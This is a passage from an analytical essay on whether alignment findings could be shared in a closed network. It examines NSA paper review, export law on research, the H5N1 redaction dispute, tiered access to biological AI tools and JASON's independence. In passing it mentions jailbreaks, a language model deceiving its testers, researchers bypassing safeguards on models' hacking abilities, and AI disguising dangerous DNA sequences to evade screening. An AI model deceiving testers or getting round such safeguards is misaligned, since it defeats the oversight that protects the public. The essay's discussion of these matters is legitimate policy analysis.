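Wallerstein reported in 1982 that NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found only two with implications for national security. The authors and the agency settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau gives a total of 35 papers for the same period, but also says that NSA asked for changes in two.

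By January 1988 researchers had submitted more than 500 papers to NSA. The agency had stopped giving exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had withheld work at its request. The following year, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported a spokeswoman's statement that NSA approved about 93% of submissions. If that rate applied to the first 500 papers, NSA had objected to about 35 of them. This is a rough guess, because she didn't say what period the rate covered or what counted as approval. Some objections may have concerned only a sentence or two.

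Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, argued that NSA's review scheme had failed, citing the journalist James Bamford's claim in a 1982 book that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Later totals make that claim hard to believe. In 1982 the whole field was publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and over the next five or six years NSA received about 80 a year. Because the field was growing, these numbers don't give an exact participation rate, but they suggest that many researchers cooperated.

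Pierce argued more convincingly that a voluntary scheme could not guarantee that NSA saw every paper. He proposed that Congress authorise limited compulsory review, with enough legal protection to satisfy the First Amendment. He also looked at earlier voluntary censorship in the United States. During the First World War, the press scheme largely failed because publications outside it printed what its members withheld. Compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when the government issued a narrow code identifying the kinds of military information to withhold. NSA was in a worse position than the wartime censors because it did not want to identify everything it considered sensitive.

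NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical advance, might get past the reviewers and do serious damage. It expected this risk to grow as more people entered the field. High approval rates and good attendance could not remove the risk, because one missed paper might matter more than 500 harmless ones. The two publications that best fit the description of a blockbuster, Diffie and Hellman's paper and the account of RSA, had both come out before the scheme began.

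NSA's most reliable gain from the reviews may have been information. Landau pointed out that it is much easier to know what competitors are doing if they send you their papers. A closed network could give its organisers the same benefit even if it never blocked a publication, although authors might be less willing to send in drafts once they realised this.

The scheme seems to have faded away. Corrigan-Gibbs writes that it was in use for a decade, and Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Inman gave no date, but NSA still described it as active in August 1989.

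Inman also came to think he had overestimated the danger. Foreign governments and others adopted the new methods more slowly than he had expected, so NSA lost less than it had feared. He said that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly good encryption could reach the companies that needed it, citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. This is one official's recollection decades later, and NSA's records of what it could read remain mostly closed. If he was right, NSA was trying to delay methods that did it limited harm and that American companies needed.

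### Results that had already spread

In 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, all at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, devised a way for people to prove who they are using a smart card. The card proves that it holds a secret number without revealing anything about the number, whereas an ordinary password stops being secure once a dishonest shopkeeper has seen it.

A simplified version uses a public number n, the product of two very large primes that nobody knows. All the arithmetic is modulo n, so only the remainder after dividing by n counts. The card has a secret number s, and its owner publishes v = 1/s². To prove its identity, the card picks a random number r and sends x = r². The checker then asks for either r or r × s. If it asked for r, it squares the answer. If it asked for r × s, it squares the answer and multiplies by v. Either way, the result should be x.

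An impostor can prepare for either question but not both, and so gets caught half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance of fooling the checker is about one in a million. The checker does not learn s, because the random r hides it. The full scheme uses several secrets at once to reduce the number of rounds, but the idea is the same. A mathematician who heard it in a lecture could easily remember it.

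Shamir and his colleagues applied for a US patent on their work on 9 July 1986 and spent that summer speaking about it at universities in Israel, Europe and the United States, and at two large conferences in California. On 6 January 1987, three days before the legal deadline, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the US Army's request. The three Israelis had to warn every American who had learned of the work that disclosing it could mean prison, and to give the Patent Office the names of all the foreigners who had learned of it. Shamir also had to tell the organisers of a forthcoming conference to destroy the copies made for referees, and he asked them what to do if the order was still in force when the paper was due to be published or presented.

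The application mentioned possible military uses, so the Patent Office had sent it to the defence agencies. According to Defense Department spokesmen, the Army's evaluators did not know that the inventors were foreigners or that they had already publicised the work. NSA's cryptographers knew both facts, but nobody had told them about the order. The government withdrew the order within two days after American researchers and a New York Times reporter started calling NSA. The agency would not comment. Shamir was convinced that NSA had helped, and he publicly thanked its staff when he presented the paper in May.

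Landau thinks the Army's order would probably have collapsed anyway. The episode still counts in favour of the voluntary scheme, because by then NSA had a working relationship with the researchers and a good knowledge of their published work. The Army had neither, and it tried to classify something that several audiences had already heard.

Ralph Merkle, whose paper Hellman had presented at Cornell, ran into a similar dispute in 1989. He was working for Xerox in California and had written a paper on fast encryption in software. Most good encryption at the time required special hardware, but Merkle's method could encrypt four to eight million bits a second on a workstation. Xerox decided not to publish the paper.

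Accounts differ on why Xerox did not publish the paper. Xerox executives said NSA had reviewed it and preferred that the company not publish it, but they described the decision as an ordinary business matter and denied giving in to pressure. NSA said it had no record of any review. The paper may not have gone through the voluntary scheme, since Xerox said it had shown the paper to government officials while seeking a licence to export a program.

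On 13 July John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant, sent the full text to more than 8,000 sites over Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. In his announcement, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), he claimed that NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. He also wrote that Xerox had been handing out the paper for months, without conditions, before NSA heard about it. Gilmore offered copies for $10 each so that the paper would count as published and fall outside the export rules. Merkle told the sites that had received the paper that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

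Markoff traces Gilmore's copy to a colleague whom Merkle had asked for comments. The colleague passed the paper on because they were worried that NSA had restricted it. The paper therefore leaked because of a request for secrecy. Gilmore faced no criminal charges, and Xerox decided not to sue.

In both cases the attempt at control came months after the researchers had begun showing people their work. Academics normally share work early, and Hellman remarked that researchers who could not publish would "give 100 talks before they submit it for publication". NSA had complained from the start that reviewing papers while journals were considering them was dangerous. These episodes suggest that it was right, although the problem began even earlier, because colleagues have usually seen drafts and heard the main idea by the time there is a manuscript. To contain a finding, a closed network would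 need its members to be careful from the first promising result, as Conjecture asked its staff to be.

### Whether alignment research is similar enough

NSA and the researchers may have gotten along because they seldom had anything to argue about. Wallerstein warned against assuming that the procedure would work in other fields, and listed the features that made cryptography unusual. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. NSA used cryptography itself and understood it, and few papers caused any trouble.

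Academic cryptography was small enough in 1982 that an NSA official could know nearly everyone in it, and an author who ignored a reasonable request would have to face colleagues who had complied. Alignment research is far larger, even if one doesn't count every paper on jailbreaks or the internal workings of language models. The work comes from competing companies, universities, nonprofits and pseudonymous forum users. Many authors also post their papers online as soon as they finish them, so a reviewer who received a paper on the day of submission might see it no earlier than the public.

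A closed network that admitted only a few dozen people could still be as small as the field of cryptography once was. Its members might keep their own findings private, at least for a while. But they would have no influence over the much larger number of researchers outside, and Pierce's example from the First World War would apply.

Finding a reviewer as competent as NSA would be even harder. Inman told Congress in 1980 that the government or its collaborators had already examined every idea emerging from public research, usually some years earlier. If so, NSA's reviewers could often recognise a dangerous result because they had seen it before, and they knew which codes it would affect. The staff of a large AI developer have similar knowledge of their own models and can tell whether a new jailbreak works on them. The consequences of findings about training are harder to predict. MIRI could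 not tell where its own work would lead, and an outside reviewer would have had even less information.

The most knowledgeable reviewers would also have their own interests, as NSA did. In the 1970s it advised on the Data Encryption Standard, a code that the government adopted for its own computers and banks came to use widely. When academics accused NSA of weakening the code, Inman called the charge "totally false". Declassified records later showed that NSA had tried to persuade IBM, which designed the code, to shorten its key from 64 bits to 48, and that they had compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise made the search 256 times shorter. NSA wanted American companies to be safe from their competitors, but it also wanted to keep reading foreign messages. An AI company that reviewed other people's alignment research would have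 a similar conflict of interest, since the papers might expose flaws in its products or contain methods it could use.

It is harder to say how many alignment papers reviewers would object to, because researchers disagree about what is dangerous, as the replies to Leake showed. If reviewers objected as rarely as NSA did, to 4% to 7% of papers, and the field produced 2,000 papers a year (a number chosen only for illustration), they would have 80 to 140 disputes to settle each year. NSA had two in the period that Wallerstein described, and could deal with each author individually.

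## What happened when export rules and redaction were applied to unclassified science?

Researchers could ignore NSA's requests about their papers because the review was voluntary, but export law is compulsory and applies to knowledge as well as goods. The US government has used it against people who shared unclassified research with foreigners, and has also asked journals to leave out the dangerous parts of papers. A closed network would face the same difficulties, because it would share unpublished findings across borders and show vetted readers what the public could not see.

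### Export rules for knowledge

The United States has two main sets of export rules, and both cover technical information. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and military services. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods and technology, including those with both civilian and military uses. Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A professor in Ohio may therefore need the same licence to explain a controlled process to a Chinese student in the laboratory as to email a description of it to Beijing. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

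According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), officials applied export rules to open scientific meetings in the United States because foreigners in the audience might take the information home. Joseph Meyer relied on the same reading of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) in his 1977 letter about cryptography. In August 1982, the Defense Department objected to unclassified papers at an optical engineering conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew more than 100 of them at short notice.

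The National Academies were already studying the problem. Their panel, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, reported that autumn. It found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open publication. According to the National Research Council's summary, the panel concluded that secrecy would chill science and eventually weaken the technology that American security depended on.

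The Corson panel did accept limits on a small grey area of unclassified university research if four conditions held. The field had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. The work had to have direct military uses, or involve production techniques with both civilian and military uses. The information had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. And the United States had to be its only source, apart from any friendly countries with equally secure controls. Many insights into training AI would meet the first condition, but few would meet the last, because capable laboratories in China work on the same problems.

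In 1985 President Reagan issued NSDD-189, a directive that made classification the normal way to restrict federally funded fundamental research. According to *Contract Accord 7*, guidance from UIDP, an association of universities and companies, the directive bars the government from restricting how researchers conduct or report such work unless it has classified it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The Defense Department told its branches in 2010 to follow the same principle.

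NSDD-189 was meant to eliminate the vague category of research that is unclassified but still restricted, and a closed network for alignment findings would belong in that category. The directive limits what the government may do with research it funds, and companies can keep their own results private, so it does not forbid such a network. But a private network cannot classify anything, so it could not use the criminal penalties that protect classified information.

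Nuclear weapons are the main statutory exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making or using them is secret from the moment it is created, even by a private scientist with no government funding. A court relied on this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the article drew on public sources. The injunction ended after a newspaper published similar information, so even the strictest American law on private knowledge did not keep secret what outsiders could piece together.

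### What a closed network would lose

Export law has its own protection for open science, the fundamental research exclusion. *Fundamental Research*, a page from SLAC, a national laboratory at Stanford, quotes the definition in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The definition covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". If the researchers intend to publish the results of such research, the EAR do not apply to those results. *Deemed Exports FAQs*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, adds that the work qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it.

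The exclusion therefore depends on what the researchers have agreed to. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that a project does not qualify if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if the staff have accepted limits on the citizenship of team members. Under the ITAR wording reproduced by Oklahoma State University, university research does not qualify if "the University or its researchers" accept other restrictions on publishing the results. So a promise by one scientist may disqualify a project, just as a clause in the university's contract can.

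A closed network would ask its members for such promises. Once researchers or companies decide to restrict their own results, those results become subject to the EAR, according to a note to BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the section that sets out the exclusion.

Suppose an American researcher emails a draft to a colleague in Germany before submitting it to a journal. The EAR do not apply, because the researcher intends to publish the draft. If the researcher posts it to a closed network whose members may not pass it on, sending it to Germany is an export, and showing it to a German colleague in California is a deemed export. The EAR allow a temporary delay in publication while a sponsor checks a paper for patentable inventions or the sponsor's confidential information, but a network that kept a capability insight private indefinitely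 could not rely on that allowance.

Without the exclusion, members need a licence only if the finding matches an entry on the Commerce Control List, or if the destination, the recipient or the intended use is restricted. An explanation of why a language model deceives its testers probably matches no entry, so a member could usually share it with a colleague in Canada or Germany. If a tester got a model to give instructions for producing a controlled pathogen, a finding that included those instructions might well match an entry.

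For most alignment findings, then, the burden would be administrative. Somebody would have to check every item against the list and record every reader's nationality. Permissions in porby's design already varied by item and employer, and they would have to vary by nationality too. Universities would have more at stake than companies, because their laboratories depend on foreign students and the exclusion spares them from screening who sees what. Some universities might not let their staff join.

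### Export controls on AI models

For 22 months the control list did contain an entry for AI. BIS created it in January 2025, as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, to control the weights of the most advanced closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 10^26 computing operations in training. The entry exempted models whose weights the developer had published, as well as closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

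Exporting controlled weights to any country would have required a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that BIS would have presumed approval for exports to a group of allied countries and denial for exports elsewhere. Permanent regular employees of companies from the allied countries could have seen the weights without a deemed-export licence. That exemption would have suited a network of large companies better than one that included visiting students and independent researchers.

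The rule covered model weights but not research findings. It also kept the EAR's general preference for publication, since a developer could avoid the control entirely by releasing its model to the public. A developer trying to keep a dangerous model private would therefore have had more export paperwork than one that posted it online.

In May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody ever had to comply. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The department formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim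 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission also removed the entry for model weights.

The government can still restrict a technology that is not on the list. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched off the models for everyone.

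Two weeks later the department exempted "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which is a different sense of the word from the one alignment researchers use.

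The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had stated in three advisory opinions, the latest in 2014, that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued. But an order can have its effect well before a court rules on it, and this one lasted only 18 days.

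The American members of a closed network could receive a similar letter. The order would be easier to obey if the network already had a record of each member's citizenship, but it would be much less effective at containing information. Anthropic could leave a foreign user with only old answers by cutting off access to Fable, but a foreign researcher who lost access to the network would still remember its findings.

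### One conviction and two lawsuits

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing unclassified research. Through a small company in Knoxville, he worked on an Air Force project that used plasma to control airflow over drone wings. Two of his graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, had access to technical data from the project, and in 2006 he took related material on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008 of violating the Arms Export Control Act, among other charges, and a judge sentenced him to four years.

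The project was roughly compartmentalized at first. An American student was supposed to handle the controlled data while the Chinese student worked on other parts of the research. The separation broke down as the students shared progress reports. People working on the same problem need to know what their colleagues have found, so a network that divided a research question among compartments would regularly face the same pressure to share.

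Roth argued that he had not known the data were on the government's list of military items. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors needed to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful. A warning from the university's export officer made that much easier to prove. Prosecutions of academics for this offence are rare, and a member who innocently forwarded the wrong file would be in a far better position than Roth. But a network that labelled its controlled items would give every reader the kind of warning that hurt his defence.

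Other academics challenged the rules themselves. Pierce argued in 1984 that ITAR restricted speech in advance without guaranteeing that a court would review each refusal, and cited a non-binding internal Justice Department memorandum that also found the restraint on cryptography unconstitutional. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government after the State Department told him he would need a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle.

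Bernstein won in the trial court, which held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 a panel of three appeal judges agreed by two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint. People usually remember that ruling, but the appeals court withdrew it four months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and the case went back to the trial court. A judge dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it had no intention of enforcing the remaining rules against Bernstein. He had won a good deal in practice, but without a binding appeal decision.

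Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing code without a licence, but not the same code in electronic form. He sued and lost in the trial court. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the question of whether the export rules were constitutional back to the trial court because the rules had just changed, and said that national security interests could still justify some regulation.

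So neither case established that the government may never license the export of code. They settle even less about a closed network, because both men wanted to publish their work to everyone. The cases would help a former member resist a government ban on publishing a finding, but they would do little for a network that wanted to share one only with selected foreigners.

### The bird flu papers

The nearest precedent for tiered access comes from influenza research. By early 2012 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted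 its paper to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for both projects.

The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. It wanted health officials and scientists with a legitimate need to receive the full versions privately. The board could not compel anyone. Both journals were willing to consider removing the details if the government set up a workable way to get them to the people who needed them.

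Nobody managed to set up a system for sharing the details only with people who needed them, and it proved hard even to say who should qualify. Countries with outbreaks and laboratories working on vaccines, diagnostic tests and surveillance all needed to know which mutations to look for. Fouchier said that his team's list of experts who ought to see the details ran to well over 1,000 people, and he doubted that information would stay secret once more than ten people had it. Conjecture's arithmetic for its own staff supports his doubt when applied to a list of that size. If 1,000 readers each had a 99.9% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them kept it would be 37%. With a 99% chance each, it would be less than one in 20,000.

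The Freedom of Information Act also made it risky for a federal agency to keep the full papers and distribute them to vetted readers. The act exempts classified documents, but these papers were unclassified, so the agency might have had to give them to anyone who asked. Classifying them would have solved that problem but kept most of the intended foreign readers from seeing them.

Because of export law, keeping the details from terrorists also made it harder to share them with the people fighting the disease. The Commerce Control List covers technology for producing dangerous pathogens, and the researchers were exempt only because they intended to publish. If they withheld the methods, the Export Administration Regulations would apply, and they might need a licence to send the methods to a health ministry in Indonesia or Egypt, though they could publish them to the whole world without one.

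In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers, journal editors, funders and flu experts. They discussed who would hold the restricted details and under what conditions to release them, and concluded that no one could set up such a system quickly. They preferred to delay both papers and eventually publish them in full. Countries' willingness to share virus samples was also at stake. Fouchier's team had started from an Indonesian strain, and WHO members had agreed only the year before on a framework for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of studying them. Letting American officials decide who could read the results would have strained that agreement.

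The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further changes. Fouchier had made clear that his virus was less deadly than early reports implied, since the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. The board also heard that knowing the mutations could help countries monitor the virus, and that there was still no practical way to share the details selectively. Board member Michael Osterholm complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

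It is hard to say how much of the reversal the missing channel caused. Several things had changed at once, and the six dissenters evidently still thought Fouchier's details were too dangerous to release. But the board's original plan depended on a channel. Once it was clear there would be none, the board had to choose between publishing everything and denying the details to the health officials it had wanted to help.

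Redaction might not have contained much anyway. Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the board made its recommendation. Flu experts already knew that the virus could become airborne in mammals, and roughly how his team had done it. So redaction could have protected only the specifics, which Bostrom would call a data hazard.

The Dutch government separately told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, because European rules also controlled technology related to dangerous pathogens. Those rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, and Fouchier thought his work qualified. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His employer then challenged the requirement in court to avoid setting a precedent.

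In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, ruling that the research had a practical aim, so it was not basic research, and that an unpublished manuscript was not yet in the public domain. In 2015 an appeal court set the judgment aside on procedural grounds, because Fouchier already had his licence and had nothing more to gain from a ruling, but it did not settle the main question. A European member of a closed network therefore could not assume that the exemption for science would apply, and much alignment research has a more obvious practical aim than Fouchier's did.

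### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick infant. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and none of the existing antitoxins appeared to work well against this one. After consulting federal agencies, the two scientists left the toxin's genetic sequence out of the paper and planned to release it once there was a treatment.

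Here one laboratory held both the sample and the sequence, so it could keep the secret without anyone else's cooperation, and there was an obvious date for ending the secrecy. But other botulism researchers complained that they could not examine the strain or check the claim. Federal scientists later obtained the strain and published its genome about a year after the original announcement. The supposedly new toxin turned out to be a hybrid of two known types, and work led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

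The laboratory kept the secret for about as long as it wanted to, which was the best containment of any case here. But the danger that justified the secrecy was much smaller than it had seemed, and outside scientists established this once they had the strain. An alignment team that withheld a result because no defence existed might make the same mistake. It could reduce that risk by giving the result early to an independent group with the skill to look for a defence.

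### Tiered access to biological tools and data

Biologists returned to the idea of tiered access in 2026 because some AI tools that help design vaccines could also help design more harmful viruses. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) proposed sorting biological AI tools into four levels of risk. A program that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at the lowest level and open to everyone. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens, and validated with new experiments on how different variants behave, would be at the highest.

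The checks on users become stricter at each level and depend on whether the user downloads the whole model or only sends it questions over the internet.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it remotely |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
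| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

For level 2, an institutional email address might be enough. For level 3, the provider might hold a video call or check a passport, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. For level 4, it would also examine grant documents or phone a colleague who knew about the project. Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from companies that sell synthetic DNA, which already screen customers who order sequences similar to those of pathogens or toxins.

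This is a much more detailed answer to who qualifies than anyone had in 2012, but such checks tend to favour researchers at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. The countries that most needed the H5N1 details would have been among those at a disadvantage. The framework asks providers to be flexible and suggests having a person review each case, which many academic laboratories can't afford.

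Remote use is the best part of the design. The provider keeps the model, can watch for suspicious requests, and can withdraw access from someone who misuses it. A user who has downloaded the model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, restricted only by a licence agreement. Part of a closed network could also work remotely, with members submitting models to be scored on a secret test set without seeing the questions. But an insight about training can't be used remotely, because a member has to learn it to use it.

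*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, summarises another proposal, which concerns the data from which such tools learn. Writing in *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues suggested five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. The strictest controls would apply to a narrow class of new data, chiefly results that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how it evades immunity. Evidence from two existing models suggests that withholding data can work. ESM3 and Evo 2 did markedly worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left relevant viral sequences out of the training data.

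The H5N1 results would clearly fall within that class. The proposal cites systems that already give vetted researchers access to private medical records, so data gatekeepers are no longer a new idea. In an outbreak, however, officials need to share data quickly and widely, and tiered access slows them down. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this tension, which also led the WHO meeting to prefer full publication.

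A private or international host would avoid the freedom-of-information problem, since the US act applies only to federal agencies. A host run by the US government would not, and might also put off foreign users. Carter and Butchello raise this question of trust about the American national laboratories, although the laboratories have the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures that smaller organisations lack. They offer no solution to the problem of export law. One small international organisation in their case studies expected to pay for legal advice on it, and the framework lists export controls among the things to consider in a licence agreement. A biological tool or dataset withheld from publication could therefore still need an export licence before a vetted foreigner used it.

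Journals have moved further, though most still require authors to release their data and tools, and several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what to withhold. In 2025 *Science* published work from Microsoft on whether AI could disguise dangerous sequences well enough to pass DNA companies' screening, and accepted that some of the data and code would be available only to approved applicants. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, agreed to manage the access. The advisory board had wanted much the same arrangement for Fouchier's paper in the same journal. This time a host had agreed before publication, the amount of material was modest, and no health ministry needed it urgently.

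Academics may still have little reason to take part. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by a member of academic promotion committees, says it took years to persuade those committees to give credit for open-source software. Most committees would not yet consider a restricted release a comparable achievement, and the researcher who made one would also have to keep paying to run it.

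## Can outside advisers see secrets and stay independent?

Universities give academics little credit for work that only approved readers can see, but some eminent American scientists have spent their summers on such work since the 1960s. They belong to JASON, a group that advises the US government on technical questions. Its members hold security clearances and read secret material without working for the agencies that own it. Some AI developers have recently tried something similar, showing confidential evidence to outside reviewers who then publish their conclusions. A closed network could have its work checked in either way, as long as the reviewers could disagree with the network without suffering for it.

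### How JASON works

About 20 atomic physicists, most of them theorists, founded JASON in January 1960 to advise on nuclear matters after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) put its membership at 30 to 40, only half of them physicists. The total may be higher if it includes senior advisers. *The Secret History of the JASONs* (Aftergood, 2006) noted that Finkbeiner had interviewed 36 members for an earlier book and counted them as roughly half the group.

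JASON's scientists meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. Five to ten government agencies sponsor them and send questions, which must be specific and answerable. JASON bases its answers on equations and scientific first principles and stays out of policy. In 2011, half to three-quarters of its studies were classified.

JASON's sponsors have no say in who joins. Its management appoints itself and invites all new members, who can stay as long as they like unless management asks them to leave. In 2011 Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to become its head, had been a member for 14 years, which was less than the median. Long-serving members remember past programmes that sponsors may not know about, but long service can also make a group slow to change. JASON began admitting scientists from other fields only after some acrimony, and in 2011 only a tenth of its members were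 women. An alignment network that chose its own members could keep out a sponsor's favourites, but it might also keep out people who would notice what its members miss.

JASON's members think they are most useful on classified science. Small, isolated groups of government scientists do this research and cannot send it out for peer review, so they can lose touch with reality. In 2008, for example, intelligence officials asked JASON whether high-frequency gravitational waves mattered to national security. JASON concluded that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong" and that there could be no threat, according to *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. JASON also studied an electrically powered gun for the army and found no realistic way to make one small enough for a tank. The Pentagon ended that programme.

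A closed network for alignment findings would be another small community whose work outsiders could not check, so it might need advisers like these. But JASON depends on sponsors to define their questions well, and many alignment questions are still vague. MIRI, for example, was still trying to clarify its basic concepts when it closed its research.

JASON's members keep coming for reasons other than money. In 2004 they earned $850 a day and could have made ten times that consulting for industry. Finkbeiner found that they admired one another, enjoyed working together on unfamiliar problems and cared about the country's security. Even so, attendance was the group's biggest challenge, because members also had laboratories to run and families to see. But their university careers probably help JASON too, because members can publish their own research openly for the rest of the year. Secrecy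 applies to only part of their summer, whereas at MIRI and Conjecture it covered much of people's main work.

JASON advises its sponsors but gives other scientists very little they can build on. Most of its reports go into classified programmes or government decision-making, and JASON does not formally track what happens to them. Exceptions include a 1995 study that found nuclear weapons could be judged reliable without test explosions. That finding allowed the Clinton administration to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

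Sponsors can withhold even unclassified reports. The Department of Agriculture refused to release one about estimating crop production. Officials classified another, on satellite performance, in response to a Freedom of Information Act request.

A closed network can be exposed through the files of anyone who sponsors it or uses its advice, however discreet its own members are. The public first heard of JASON through the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War that mentioned the group and was published by newspapers in 1971. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the history, was not a member of JASON.

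### Two disputes with the Pentagon

In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, told JASON to admit three people it had chosen. JASON replied that they did not meet its criteria. DARPA then ended its own funding, which was nearly half of JASON's budget, and the contract through which other sponsors paid. JASON would have closed if a more senior Pentagon office had not given it a new contract and funding. Finkbeiner concludes that a government wanting honest advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you".

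The new arrangement had a similar weakness. MITRE, a nonprofit corporation that works for the government, managed JASON under a five-year Pentagon contract, and other agencies could commission studies by adding small contracts to that one. In late March 2019, days before the main contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled its plan to award another. It offered to pay for one study, but without the contract structure that other agencies needed to commission their own. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reported that the office responsible refused to discuss its reasons. One office could therefore put at risk JASON's work for all its clients, which ranged from the CIA to the Census Bureau.

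The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons and had JASON studies under way, temporarily took over. Congress then directed the Pentagon to keep using the group. The Pentagon's next budget request included no money for this, and the House of Representatives added $3 million for overheads. By December 2020, FAS expected "a period of relative stability".

JASON's current status is less clear. The newest reports on FAS's list date from January 2022, but the list is only a selection of unclassified work, so the lack of later reports is only weak evidence that the group has become less active.

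DARPA wanted to choose JASON's members, and in 2019 the Pentagon wanted to stop sponsoring the group, but neither dispute shows that a sponsor changed one of its findings. If JASON had ever softened a classified report for fear of losing a contract, though, the public would have had almost no way of finding out. JASON survived because it had other supporters in government, and its members could say no to sponsors because none of them depended on the group for a career. A network funded by a single AI company would have fewer other supporters to turn to.

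### What METR saw at Anthropic

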